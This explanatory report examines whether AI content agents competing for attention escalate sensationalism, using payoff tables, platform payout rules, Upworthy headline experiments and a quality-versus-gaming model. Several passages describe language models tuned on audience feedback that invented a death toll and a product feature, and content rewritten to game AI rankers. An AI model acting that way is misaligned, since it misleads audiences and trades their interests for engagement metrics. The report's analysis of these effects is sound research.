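# Do AI Content Agents Competing for Attention Escalate Sensationalism?

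## What an escalation race for attention would be

In an escalation race for attention, when one producer makes its content more extreme, its rivals' best response is to do the same. The producers in this report are content agents, which are AI systems that write or select published material and that someone adjusts, by training or by hand, according to how audiences respond. Suppose two automated video channels cover the same warehouse fire. On each, a language model writes the title and script, and a platform pays the operator for views. The first title gives the street, the time and the news that everyone got out. The second describes a toxic inferno and hints at a cover-up. If the second video draws more viewers, the first operator has a reason to make tomorrow's title more sensational. It is an open question whether the second operator then has a reason to go further still.

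### Scarce attention and how it becomes money

Both channels operate in an attention market, where producers compete for a limited amount of audience time and earn money, directly or indirectly, from what they capture. The economist Herbert Simon gave the classic statement of this scarcity in a 1971 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length. Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Caulfield's *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (2018) highlights Simon's example of a foreign ministry whose teletypes fell behind in busy periods. The ministry replaced them with much faster line printers, and apparently no one asked whether its officials could read any faster. Cheap text generation likewise increases the supply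 of text, on a larger scale, without increasing how much people can read.

Platforms sell advertising against viewers' time and share the revenue with channels. On ordinary videos, YouTube pays the channel 55% of the net revenue from ads on the video's own page. For Shorts, its brief vertical videos, YouTube pools the money from ads that run between them, divides the pool by each channel's share of eligible views in a country, and lets the channel keep 45% of its allocation. In YouTube's worked example, a country has 100 million eligible views in a month and a pool of £90,000 after music costs. A Short with 1 million of those views is allocated £900, and its maker keeps £405. If a rival gained a million views and the pool stayed the same size, that Short would earn about £401. One channel's gain therefore reduces the others' income, but the loss is spread too thinly for anyone to trace. From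 February 2027, channels with fewer than 10 million qualifying views in 90 days will also receive nothing from the pool, so the last few views needed to reach that threshold will be worth far more than the rest.

Facebook's scheme, which paid out nearly $3 billion in 2025, also pays creators for views. It doesn't count repeat views or views shorter than five seconds, and Facebook advises creators that reactions, comments and shares can boost distribution, which brings more views and more pay (Facebook, 2026).

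A ranking system is the software that decides which items each user sees and in what order. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* explains that Facebook gathers the posts a user could see, collects signals about each post and the user's past behaviour, predicts what the user will do with the post, and combines the predictions into a score that sets the order. A lightweight model cuts the candidates to about 500 before the final scoring. The predictions cover likely comments, shares and viewing time, but they also draw on surveys that ask whether a post was worth the user's time, and the system moves some problem content down. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that X's published code predicts 15 kinds of reaction, from replies and reposts to blocks and reports, and scores each post independently of the others in the batch. Posts compete when the system orders them by score, so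 a new post with a higher score moves an older one down the feed without changing the older post's score.

An engagement metric is the behaviour that a platform or trainer measures and rewards. Gaming is effort that raises the metric while making the content worse for the user. Neither Facebook nor X simply counts clicks, so a title that attracts a click but leads the user to report the post may lower the post's score overall.

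### Sensationalism, clickbait, disinformation and persuasion

Sensationalism is presentation that exaggerates threat, conflict, emotion or novelty to gain attention, whether or not the claims are true. Clickbait is a headline or thumbnail that attracts clicks by withholding or overstating what the content contains. Disinformation is false or fabricated claims that a producer presents as fact. Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does.

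Clickbait, sensationalism, persuasion and disinformation do not always occur together. "You have been storing tomatoes wrong" is clickbait but not frightening, and a sober notice that gives true infection figures and asks people to get vaccinated is only persuasion. El and Zou (2025) trained language models on the verdicts of simulated audiences, and their paper, *Moloch's Bargain*, includes several posts about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan. One calls it a devastating blast, ends on an exclamation mark and correctly gives at least 78 dead. Another is about as lurid but gives 80 dead, a figure that appears nowhere in the source article. Only the second is disinformation. The paper also includes a calm falsehood, a sales pitch that praises the soft silicone of a watch case whose product description never mentions silicone. A count of false claims is therefore a poor measure of sensationalism,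 and emotive wording is a poor sign that a post is false.

### A payoff table for two channels

In the fire example, each operator has two choices, plain or sensational. The numbers are each channel's income for a day after costs, with the first channel's income written first.

| | Second channel plain | Second channel sensational |
|---|---|---|
| **First channel plain** | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| **First channel sensational** | 7, 2 | 3, 3 |

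If the second channel stays plain, the first earns 5 by staying plain and 7 by going sensational. If the second goes sensational, the first earns 2 by staying plain and 3 by going sensational. The first earns more by going sensational in both cases, and the second faces the same payoffs, so both go sensational and earn 3. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that no channel can gain by changing its strategy alone, because one that went back to plain would drop from 3 to 2. Both would prefer the 5 they would earn if both stayed plain, but neither can reach that outcome alone. Game theorists call this structure the prisoner's dilemma.

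The fall from 5 to 3 is open to question. If the channels divided a fixed pool of 10, two sensational channels would still earn 5 each, as before. Each would still do better by escalating, since a channel that escalated alone might earn 7 and leave the other with 3. But when both escalated, the operators would lose nothing and only the audience would be worse off. For earnings to fall to 3 each, either the pool has to shrink, because viewers leave or advertisers pay less, or sensational content has to cost more to make.

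*C-SEO Bench* (2025) measured a similar effect in a related practice, rewriting web pages so that AI search assistants rank them higher. In its simulations, early adopters of the best rewriting methods made significant gains, which shrank steadily as more rivals adopted the same method. Because a page can rise only by passing another, the result illustrates how the 7 gradually disappears, but it can't show whether everyone ends up below where they started.

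The two-choice game traps both channels, but it isn't strictly a race, because sensational was the better choice whatever the rival did. It becomes a race when the channels play again one level up. Once both are sensational, a more extreme title may beat the rival's. If a channel that escalates alone goes from 3 to 5 and leaves its rival with 0, while both escalating leaves each with 1, the same reasoning leads both to escalate again. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a set of experiments on cooperation between language models, includes a many-choice game of this type, the Traveler's Dilemma, as a model of escalation cascades and bidding wars. The escalation stops when another step no longer benefits a channel, perhaps because viewers have stopped believing the titles.

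Writers on AI often call such traps "Moloch". The name comes from Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay about competitions in which those who sacrifice some other value gain an advantage, and the rest have to follow. Alexander took the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, and Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* traces El and Zou's title back through the essay to the poem.

If viewers who feel cheated stop coming back, a channel that goes sensational alone might earn 4 instead of 7. Against a plain rival, a plain channel would then earn 5 and a sensational one 4, so neither operator would start the race. A market that is already sensational would stay that way, though, because a channel that goes plain alone still earns 2 rather than 3. To change that market too, the loss of trust has to reduce a sensational channel's payoff whatever its rival does. Subtracting 3 from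 both sensational payoffs leaves 4 and 0, which makes plain better in every case. With these numbers, any loss above 2 is enough. If the loss is between 1 and 2, each operator does best by doing the opposite of the other, and the market settles with one plain channel and one sensational one.

Overusing clickbait does seem to lose outlets some engagement. The Media Management and Transformation Centre (2021), at Jönköping International Business School, describes a study of more than 2 million tweets and Facebook posts by media outlets. On Facebook, the study found that outlets got less interaction than they could have had when clickbait exceeded 21% of their output. However, Munger (2019), in *All the News That's Fit to Click*, argues that social recommendations now build reputation as expensive journalism once did. A viewer who clicks on a video because a friend shared it may never notice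 which channel made it, and so is unlikely to hold a clickbait title against that channel.

Repetition can also restrain a race. Suppose each channel stays plain until the other turns sensational, and then turns sensational for good. The first to turn earns 7 that day and 3 a day afterwards, instead of the 5 a day it would earn if both stayed plain. If an operator values each day's income at a fraction *d* of the previous day's, staying plain is at least as good when 5/(1 − *d*) ≥ 7 + 3*d*/(1 − *d*), or *d* ≥ ½. Two patient rivals who watch each other easily meet that condition. In a large crowd, no operator can deter all the others this way. Facebook's payment programme had about 12 million members by early 2026, more than four times as many as a year or so before, according to an analysis in The Next Web's *Facebook will pay TikTok and YouTube creators up to $3,000 a month*.

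Readers could instead punish a site by leaving it. In the model of *The Game Theory of Fake News* (2021), a reader has reason to keep reading a site only if its share of true stories exceeds *C*/(*B* + *C*), where *B* is the benefit of a true story and *C* is the harm of a false one. If a false story does three times as much harm as a true one does good, the site must be right more than 75% of the time. A site that misleads its readers can lose them all, along with whatever it gained by misleading them. However, the model covers only falsehood, and a reader who would leave over an invented death toll might stay if the site called a real explosion a "devastating blast".

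### What automation changes

Human editors faced the same payoff table long before language models existed. Automation changes the payoffs, and some of those changes make a race less likely.

An editor used to write one or two headlines, but a model can write fifty at almost no cost, and the operator can keep whichever does best. If extreme titles get more clicks, testing that many will lead the operator to them even if nobody intended it. The same process would just as readily select a good plain title if viewers preferred one.

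Feedback also becomes fast, which probably matters more. Clicks arrive within minutes, while a loss of trust may take months to show. An operator who adjusts a content agent every evening based on that day's views is tuning it to the 7 in the table, even if the true long-run figure is 4. Even a real trust penalty would therefore not restrain such operators.

One operator can run many outlets, as AI content farms do when they publish generated material in volume for advertising income or influence. Someone who owned both channels in the table would keep both plain, because their combined total is 10 if both stay plain, 9 if one is sensational, and 6 if both are. Common ownership therefore removes the race between sister channels, but not the race with outsiders. It also weakens the trust penalty, because an operator with two hundred channels can quickly replace one that viewers have learned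 to avoid.

Many rival channels also run on the same few base models. Two copies of one model tend to make similar choices when given similar instructions, so the likely outcomes in the table are the two where both channels do the same thing, worth 5 each if they stay plain and 3 each if they sensationalize. An agent that had evidence that its rival was a copy would have a reason to stay plain, and *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* reports that signals of similarity can induce cooperation between language models. Automated channels seldom get such a signal, and operators who tune the same model on the same clicks may simply push both copies to 3. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (2026) describes another way rivals affect each other. Generative tools can absorb or retrieve one creator's good work, so rivals who use those tools can put in less effort and still benefit from it. In the fire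 example, one channel pays to send someone to the scene, and the other channels use the facts in their own videos.

### Level, trend and cause

People who say that AI content is in an escalation race are usually making three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the content is highly sensational, that it is becoming more so, and that competition is the reason.

A comparison at a single point in time can support a claim about how sensational AI-written titles are compared with human-written ones. Researchers would collect both kinds of titles and ask raters who don't know which is which to score them against a fixed definition of sensationalism. The titles need to cover the same events, because a channel that covers only murders will look sensational even if its titles are sober.

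To show a trend, researchers have to repeat the measurement at several dates, using the same definition. They should also follow the same channels, since the average can rise when sensational new channels arrive, even if the older ones haven't changed. Counting sensational items can also mislead. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Clickbait or Fake News and Real News* (2020) models news organisations that serve both gullible and careful readers, and in that model a larger budget increases both real news and clickbait or fake news. Cheaper production could plausibly have the same effect, so the number of sensational items may rise while their share stays the same.

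Cause is the hardest of the three to show. A channel with no rivals, tuned on clicks, might drift towards the extreme because viewers click on extremes. That would be optimisation without a race, and removing competitors wouldn't stop it. To show that rivalry is responsible, an experimenter has to keep the model, the audience and the payment fixed and vary only whether the rivals are absent, plain or escalating. If the channel's titles grow more extreme when its rivals' titles do, that would be good evidence that rivalry is responsible.

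*CHASE* (2026) partly tests for such a race. It simulates creators who repeatedly adapt their documents to an AI ranker that never changes. Across six subject domains, the features that the ranking favoured became less closely aligned with independently judged quality. Control experiments separated adaptation to the ranking from the effects of arbitrary rewriting, which was necessary because text that a model repeatedly rewrites may drift whatever the incentive. Isolating the effect of rivalry would require another comparison, in which only one creator adapts. Outside the laboratory, the nearest equivalent is the sudden removal of a rival. If a platform bans a lurid channel and its direct competitors' titles become less sensational within weeks, while titles on unrelated subjects don't, then rivalry probably contributed to the sensationalism.

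## Which headlines and posts win clicks

The payoff table gives a sensational channel 7 against a plain rival on the assumption that audiences prefer sensational titles. The best evidence on what people click comes from Upworthy, an American site founded in 2012 that became famous for clickbait. Its records predate today's language models, but they show how human readers responded to different headlines for the same story, and an automated headline writer would learn from the same kind of response.

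### The Upworthy experiments

Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) published the records of 32,487 experiments that Upworthy ran on its own readers in *The Upworthy Research Archive*. Editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story, and a typical test compared about four of them. Each visitor to an article page saw one randomly chosen version in a sidebar. The software counted each version's impressions (times shown) and clicks. Because the assignment was random, a difference in click rates too large to be due to chance must come from the versions themselves.

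Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, obtained 22,743 of these tests and excluded those with only one headline, such as tests that varied only the picture. This left 12,448 tests, with 53,699 headlines and 205 million impressions. The researchers counted the words that a standard dictionary lists as negative ("wrong", "awful") or positive ("love", "beautiful"), then compared headlines for the same story. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

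Those percentages are relative. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise it to about 1.42%, or three more clicks in 10,000 impressions. Other differences between headlines can matter far more. In one test, four headlines about a little girl and some cartoons each contained exactly one negative word, but their click rates ranged from 0.66% for the one with "troubling" to 1.10% for the one with "crushed".

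Frightening headlines did worse than the researchers had predicted. Words linked to sadness raised clicks slightly, but words linked to fear lowered them, and anger had no clear effect. Moral language also lowered clicks, though an exploratory analysis linked outrage, scored as a blend of simpler emotions, to more clicks. An agent tuned on this audience would learn to favor sad headlines over frightening ones. Longer and simpler headlines also did better, so the agent would pick up some habits that have little to do with sensationalism. In a survey experiment in *Reading dies in complexity*, the odds that participants chose a headline were 2.8 times as high when it was simply written.

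The main Upworthy result held up in two checks. Matias (2024) reported that a fault, probably in a server cache, may have spoiled the randomisation in 22% of the tests. When Robertson and colleagues left those tests out, their findings were nearly identical. Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, had two language models judge the tone of the headlines instead of counting words. Negative headlines still got more clicks, but positive ones no longer got fewer. The fear result also depends on a word list, so it may be less reliable than the negativity result.

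Other audiences respond differently. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* pools more than 150,000 randomised headline tests from 398 news platforms and finds no average effect of negative wording, but large differences between platforms. Its follow-up experiments, with 8,369 participants, may help explain why. People looking for credible news took negative wording as a sign of manipulation and engaged less, while the same wording could appeal more to people looking for enjoyment. The payoff for going sensational, in the payoff table's terms, may therefore be 7 on one site and less than 5 on another.

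Even if sensational titles have no effect on clicks on average, channels could still compete by making their titles more sensational. Noh and Soroka (2025), in *Negativity Biases Online*, followed the choices of roughly 25,000 SmartNews users for six months and found lasting differences between individuals. A ranking system that learns these tastes can send lurid titles mainly to the people who click on them, so a channel could profit from such titles even if most readers dislike them.

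### Posts about political opponents

Hostility towards a rival group seems to attract more engagement than negativity in general. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) examined 2.73 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Each word that referred to the opposing political side, including the names of its politicians, was associated with about 67% higher odds that people shared the post. In most of the news outlets' data, a negative emotion word was associated with only 5 to 8% more shares. On liberal outlets' Facebook pages, each word about conservatives was associated with more than three times as many angry reactions.

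These are correlations, and a post can name an opponent without attacking them. One of the most shared posts from a liberal outlet announced that President Trump had been impeached. It counted as a post about the out-group because it contained Trump's name, but people would probably have shared that news however the outlet worded it.

In *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025) went back to Upworthy's randomised tests to separate the effect of wording from that of the news itself. Across 43,932 headlines and 164 million impressions, negativity about out-groups raised clicks by 14.1%, and negativity about in-groups by only 1.6%. The 14.1% is well below the 67% in the earlier study, perhaps partly because that study measured sharing rather than clicking, which is private. Robertson and colleagues point out that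 sharing is public and that people use it to signal which group they belong to.

Share totals also depend on how many people a platform shows a post to. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) avoids this problem by measuring how often people reacted to the posts they saw. Users favourited 4.6% of posts that showed partisan animosity and 5.23% of other political posts, and they reshared both at almost the same rate. These rates combine many kinds of account, though, and *Negative expressions are shared more on Twitter for public figures* reports that negativity helps public figures more than ordinary users. An anonymous automated channel may be more like an ordinary user and so gain less from negativity than a public figure would.

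The kind of content that gets the most engagement can also change quickly. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* studied partisan accounts around two events in July 2024, the attempt to assassinate Trump and the end of Biden's campaign. Hostility to the other side was usually the best predictor of engagement, but solidarity with one's own side became significantly more predictive right after each event. An operator who retuned an AI agent every evening would have followed that shift within days.

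Evidence from Facebook also suggests that negative news does not always win. Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, classified 6.1 million posts by 97 news organisations in six countries. After adjustment for differences between outlets, countries and dates, negative posts received about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than other posts, with no significant difference in shares. The classifier counted bad events as well as harsh wording, so a sober report of a fatal crash would be negative. The result depends on the adjustment. In the raw data, the median negative post on a non-political subject drew 107 reactions, against 59 for other non-political posts. The adjusted figures are the better guide, but they still compare different stories, whereas Upworthy compared different headlines for the same story.

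*Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports that people share negative articles more than other articles, though the difference varies by news site and platform. It also reports a larger difference for articles about political opponents. An agent rewarded for shares could therefore become more hostile than one rewarded for reactions, even with the same readers.

### Whether the response rises or peaks

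Headlines that withhold information gain clicks only up to a point. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) scored Upworthy headlines for concreteness, meaning how easily a reader can picture what the words refer to. On a scale that runs up to 5, "tomato" scores 5 and "idea" 1.62. The study compared 35,910 headlines in 8,977 tests, each of which used the same image for every headline.

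In the fitted model, the effect of making one headline more concrete than the others in its test is 0.168 − 0.058*M* on the log-odds of a click, where *M* is the average concreteness of all the headlines in that test. At click rates near 1%, as here, a 0.05 increase in log-odds means about 5% more clicks. The effect is zero when *M* is about 2.9, so adding detail tends to help when *M* is lower and hurt when it is higher. Among the vaguest headlines, the model predicts a click rate of 0.91% for a more concrete version and 0.86% for a vaguer one. Among the most concrete, it predicts 1.06% for the more concrete version and 1.17% for the vaguer one.

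A writer who followed the clicks would thus settle on a moderately vague headline, which could still be blatant clickbait. Adding detail significantly raised clicks in only 8.7% of the tests and significantly lowered them in 50.9%, so Upworthy could often have gained clicks by withholding more detail. Its readers may have been unusually drawn to such headlines.

A peak in clicks at moderate vagueness also helps explain why earlier experiments disagree. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias list nine results on curiosity headlines: three negative, two positive and four with no clear effect. Adding vagueness can help in an experiment that starts with very plain headlines and hurt in one that starts with vague headlines. Research on curiosity supports this account. In *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity*, people who were told they already knew a third of a chapter's content were more likely to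 read it than people who weren't told how much they knew.

The Upworthy curve doesn't show how a channel should respond to a rival. Each test compared headlines for the same story by showing them to different visitors. A reader who sees two competing titles side by side may behave differently.

Robertson and colleagues found that negative language raised clicks, even when they allowed for a curved relationship. But their average headline contained only about 0.4 negative words, so their data provide little evidence about headlines with many. A language model asked for fifty titles can easily produce some that are far more lurid than anything Upworthy's editors tested, and clicks may well start to fall before titles become that lurid.

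A style's appeal can change over time as well as with its strength. Upworthy's click rates fell as the site aged, by much more than any change in wording would explain, and Robertson and colleagues suggest that its style worked best while it was new. Or the audience may have changed. Munger recounts that the site fell from more than 80 million monthly visitors to 20 million within a year of Facebook's November 2013 announcement that it would penalise deceptive headlines, and the readers who remained may have clicked less. In a simulated social media feed, *The Paradox of Negative News* found that negative news had an early advantage that faded within seconds, while positive news held people's interest better. Operators could respond to fading appeal by intensifying a style, but they could equally switch to a different one.

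### How many impressions a headline test needs

Suppose an operator wants to know whether a new headline beats the old one, which has Upworthy's average click rate of 1.39%. The usual standard is a test that has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of impressions that each version needs is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

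where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the click rates of the old and new headlines. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the false-alarm and detection rates. For a 2% relative lift, *p*₂ is 0.014178, and the result is about 2.8 million impressions per version. The last column of the table gives the time that a site with 100,000 impressions a day would need to test two versions.

| Relative lift | New click rate | Impressions per version | Time at 100,000 impressions a day |
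|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.42% | 2,800,000 | 56 days |
| 5% | 1.46% | 456,000 | 9 days |
| 10% | 1.53% | 117,000 | 2 days |
| 20% | 1.67% | 31,000 | 15 hours |

Halving the lift roughly quadruples the impressions a test needs, because the sample size formula divides by the square of the difference in click rates. A small site can detect a 20% lift before the story goes stale, but detecting a 2% lift takes 56 days, which is longer than a news story lasts. With 50 million impressions a day, detecting a 2% lift takes less than three hours.

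Even Upworthy gave each headline only about 3,800 impressions on average. A test that size could reliably detect only lifts of about 60% or more. If one of two headlines were truly 2% better, it would come out ahead in about 54% of tests, barely better than a coin toss.

Pooling many tests solves this problem. About 340 tests of Upworthy's size, each comparing headlines with and without an extra negative word, would supply the 5.6 million impressions needed to detect a 2% lift. Upworthy ran about 40 experiments a day, so it could have collected them in about nine days, while a site that ran one a day would need most of a year. The pooled result is a general rule about wording, which a model can apply to the next story before anyone has seen the headline. Pooling therefore favours operators with many channels and companies that run tests for many publishers. A rule learned on one platform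 can still fail on another, because negative wording helps on some of the 398 platforms and hurts on others.

Small operators will find the largest effects first. Detecting the 14.1% gain from negativity about out-groups takes about 60,000 impressions per version, or just over a day for the site in the table. A small channel could therefore learn that attacking a rival group works long before it could measure the effect of adding one sad word.

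Without enough traffic, generating more headlines mostly produces lucky winners. If four equally good headlines each got 3,800 impressions, the winner's measured click rate would on average be about 14% above their true rate through luck alone. With fifty headlines, it would be about 31%. Chartbeat, which offers AI headline testing, reports in *What AI Headline Testing reveals about audience engagement* that winning AI-assisted headlines had an average lift of 55% in early 2025, compared with 50% for other winners. Both figures count only winners, so both include some luck. Luck doesn't favour extreme headlines over plain ones, so an operator with little traffic would drift towards sensationalism more slowly than one with a lot.

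Publishers seem to have started writing more clickable headlines long before they could automate the writing. Max Planck Society's *Online headlines shift from concise to click-worthy* describes an analysis of around 40 million headlines from English-language outlets over two decades. The researchers attribute the change to competition for attention and to publishers' ability to count clicks on each headline, but the two developed together, so the trend alone can't separate their effects.

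### Clicks, satisfaction and return visits

A click shows that a headline made someone want to see more, but not whether the article satisfied them. The Upworthy archive holds only total impressions and clicks for each version, so researchers can't use it to tell whether people finished an article, felt cheated or came back the next week. Some common forms of clickbait do seem to reduce readers' goodwill. *Readers perceive question-based headlines more negatively, study shows* reports Engaging News Project research in which question headlines drew a more negative response than traditional ones and led readers to expect a worse story.

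A loss of returning readers may be much harder to detect than a gain in clicks. Suppose a plain headline has a click rate of 1.39%, and 30% of the people who click return within a week. A sensational headline gets 20% more clicks, but only 24% of those people return. For every million impressions, the plain headline brings 13,900 clicks and 4,170 returning readers, while the sensational one brings 16,680 clicks and about 4,000 returning readers. An operator who looks only at clicks would pick the sensational headline, though it brings back fewer readers.

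With the same standard of proof, the operator needs about 31,000 impressions per version to detect the extra clicks and about 2.3 million to detect the loss of returning readers. Counting returning readers also takes a week. Loss of trust is even harder to measure because people may keep clicking on a channel they distrust, so the operator would have to survey them. An operator who stops the test once the difference in clicks is clear will have collected little more than 1% of the impressions needed to detect that the sensational headline loses readers.

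## How creators behave when a platform ranks by engagement

A creator on a platform chooses both the content and its title, whereas a headline test changes only the headline. The creator can attract viewers with a better video, a more misleading title or some of each. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) analyses a game in which creators make this choice while a platform ranks their work by engagement. Most of the paper's results are theorems about an idealised platform, so how far they apply to a real one depends on how well the assumptions fit.

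### The quality-and-gaming model

Each creator makes one item and chooses how much quality, *q*, and gaming, *g*, to put into it. Quality is effort that benefits the user, such as checking facts. Gaming is the use of tricks, such as adding a sensational phrase. Both raise the item's score, but gaming takes less work.

All the creators choose at the same time. A user then arrives. The platform rules out any item this user would be better off skipping and shows the highest-scoring item that remains. That item's creator earns 1 and the others earn nothing, but every creator pays its production costs.

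In the version of the model that the paper uses most:

- score = *q* + *g*
- creator's cost = *q* + *γg*, where *γ* is at least 0 and less than 1
- user's utility = *a* + *q* − *g*/*t*

Here *γ* is the cost of gaming relative to quality, *a* is an item's value to the user if its creator puts no effort into either, and *t* is the user's tolerance for gaming. Users skip anything with negative utility, which limits gaming. A creator at that limit can game more only by adding enough quality to keep the user.

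### A worked case with two creators

The following example uses simple numbers, and its results agree with the paper's general formulas. It assumes that there are two creators, gaming is free (*γ* = 0), *a* is at least zero, and every user has *t* = 1, so utility is *a* + *q* − *g*.

Since gaming takes no effort and raises the score, each creator adds it until the user is barely willing to watch, at *g* = *a* + *q*. The score is then *q* + *g* = *a* + 2*q*, so the creator with higher quality wins. The user gains nothing from the extra quality, because gaming rises by the same amount.

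The creators are now in an all-pay auction, a contest in which everyone pays their bid and only the highest bidder wins. No fixed quality is stable, because if one creator always chose 0.4, for example, the other could choose 0.41 and win every time. In equilibrium, each creator therefore picks a quality at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Against such a rival, an item of quality *q* wins with probability *q* and costs *q*, so every choice in that range earns zero on average, while a quality above 1 costs more than the prize.

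Suppose *a* is 1 and the creators happen to pick quality levels of 0.3 and 0.8. Their gaming levels are 1.3 and 1.8, and their scores are 1.6 and 2.6. The platform shows the second item, and the user's utility is 1 + 0.8 − 1.8 = 0. If the second creator had left out the gaming, the item would have scored 0.8 and lost. An item without gaming can't win at any quality below 1, because the rival's score is always at least 1.

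If the platform ranked by quality alone, creators would have no reason to game the ranking. They would choose quality exactly as before, and the better of the two items would have an average quality of 2/3. If the platform picked an item at random, creators would put no effort into quality or gaming.

| Ranking rule | Average quality shown | Average gaming shown | User's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
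| Engagement | 2/3 | *a* + 2/3 | 0 |
| Quality only | 2/3 | 0 | *a* + 2/3 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | *a* |

These creators produce videos of equal quality whether the platform ranks by engagement or by quality. A researcher who checked only how well they researched their videos would find no difference between the two platforms.

### When gaming has a cost

Immorlica and colleagues prove that making gaming harder can lower the average quality of what users consume. The theorem applies when all users have the same tolerance, *a* is above −1, and gaming still takes less effort than producing quality.

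The worked case with *a* = 0 shows why. A creator who offers quality *q* must also do an equal amount of gaming to compete, which raises the total cost to (1 + *γ*)*q*. The prize is still 1, so creators offer less quality, and the average quality shown falls from 2/3 to (2/3)/(1 + *γ*). If gaming costs half as much as quality, the average is 0.44.

The paper suggests that platforms could improve quality by publishing their ranking rules, as Twitter did in 2023, because creators would spend less effort working out how to game them. Higher quality, however, doesn't always leave users better off. With *a* = 1, raising *γ* from 0 to 0.5 cuts the average quality shown from 0.67 to 0.14 but raises users' average utility from 0 to 0.08, because creators no longer always game to the limit.

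The theorem also applies only while gaming costs less than quality. Above that threshold, creators would stop gaming, and average quality would return to 0.67 with no gaming to offset it. A small penalty on clickbait could therefore lower quality, while one large enough to make clickbait unprofitable would help users a great deal.

### Why quality and gaming rise together

In the worked case, the item with more gaming also has higher quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this holds in every equilibrium if all users have the same tolerance for gaming and gaming takes some effort. If tolerance varies, it holds among items aimed at the same group of users, but not necessarily across groups. A lurid title is therefore a poor sign of bad content in this model, because users accept more gaming in better items.

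The researchers looked for the same pattern in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, who had answered questions about the top ten tweets in their personalised and chronological feeds. They used how angry the author seemed, on a scale from 0 to 4, as a proxy for gaming, and the number of favourites as a proxy for quality. The two had a weak positive correlation of 0.13 in the personalised feeds and 0.09 in the chronological ones. For non-political tweets, the correlations were 0.05 and roughly zero, respectively.

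Favourites are a doubtful measure of quality because they are a form of engagement. If anger attracts favourites, the data would look the same even if angry tweets were no better than others, so the test is consistent with the theorem but gives it little support.

### Engagement ranking against random choice

Users in the worked case do better with random recommendations than with engagement ranking whenever *a* is positive. The paper proves this for any number of creators and any *γ* below 1, as long as all users have the same tolerance. If *a* is zero or negative, users gain nothing under either rule.

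The result therefore depends on what an item is worth when no effort has gone into it. A friend's holiday photograph may still be worth something, but a page that an AI generated in bulk may be worth nothing, in which case random choice has no advantage. Which rule does better can also change when tolerance varies. In a version of the model based on watch time, the paper gives examples with two groups of users in which engagement ranking beats random choice, and others in which it loses.

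Varied audiences can also reduce quality. Suppose gaming takes no effort, there are two creators, and the audience consists of *N* equally large groups with very different tolerances for gaming. An item that suits one group either drives away a less tolerant group or loses to a more heavily gamed item in a more tolerant one. Each creator therefore aims at one group and puts less effort into quality because the audience is smaller. Average quality consumed is at most 1/*N* (0.25 for four groups), compared with 2/3 under quality ranking.

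With enough groups, ranking by engagement can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality. An advertising-funded platform would then have a commercial reason to rank by quality instead, if it could measure quality well enough.

### Adding more rivals

The worked case extends to more creators. With *P* creators, an item of quality *q* must beat *P* − 1 rivals, and in equilibrium its chance of doing so is again *q*. Creators then offer an average quality of 1/*P*, and the item the platform shows has an average quality of *P*/(2*P* − 1).

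| Creators | Average quality of all items | Average quality of the item shown |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

With ten creators, about 60% of items are nearly worthless, with a quality below 0.01, but users mostly see the better ones.

Gaming in the item shown equals *a* plus the item's quality, so it also falls slightly as rivals multiply. The first rival makes the biggest difference, because a creator with no rivals earns 1 for any item the user will accept and so has no need to game. Rivalry causes the gaming in this model, but increasing the number of rivals from two to a hundred does not increase it. This depends on creators earning a flat amount each time the platform shows their work. If their pay rose with watch time, even a creator with no rivals would have a reason to game.

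Chen and Suen (2023), in *Competition for Attention and News Quality*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about the entry of new outlets. In their model, readers decide how much attention to give each news outlet, and outlets decide how much to invest in quality. When new outlets enter, the industry as a whole becomes more informative, so readers give each existing outlet less attention. Those outlets then have less reason to invest, so their quality falls and readers give them even less attention. If attention takes less effort, the market can support more outlets, but quality still falls. Chen and Suen's *Online Appendix to "Competition for Attention and News Quality"* extends the model to readers who find it easier to follow outlets that share their leanings. In this version too, each outlet's stories track the facts less closely as the number of outlets grows.

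French local newspapers show a similar pattern. VoxEU's *Lessons from new evidence on the consequences of increased media competition*, a column by the economist Julia Cagé, reports that in data from 2005 to 2012 an additional newspaper led to a 16–53% fall in newspapers' size. The share of hard news fell by 9–13%, and the amount of hard news fell by 25–32%. When two papers split a town's limited readership, each can afford fewer journalists.

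Neither Chen and Suen's model nor the French figures measure sensationalism. A thinner newspaper with less public-affairs coverage may have replaced that coverage with scandal or with milder material such as recipes. The evidence that entry lowers quality is fairly good, but it is not evidence that entry makes content more extreme.

### Specialisation instead of escalation

Rivals can also compete by becoming less alike. In *Media Competition and Social Disagreement*, Perego and Yuksel (2021) model firms that sell information about a proposed policy, such as a healthcare bill. Everyone wants to know whether the bill would improve care. People differ over its other effects, such as a larger deficit or more redistribution, and each person wants to know about those that matter most to them.

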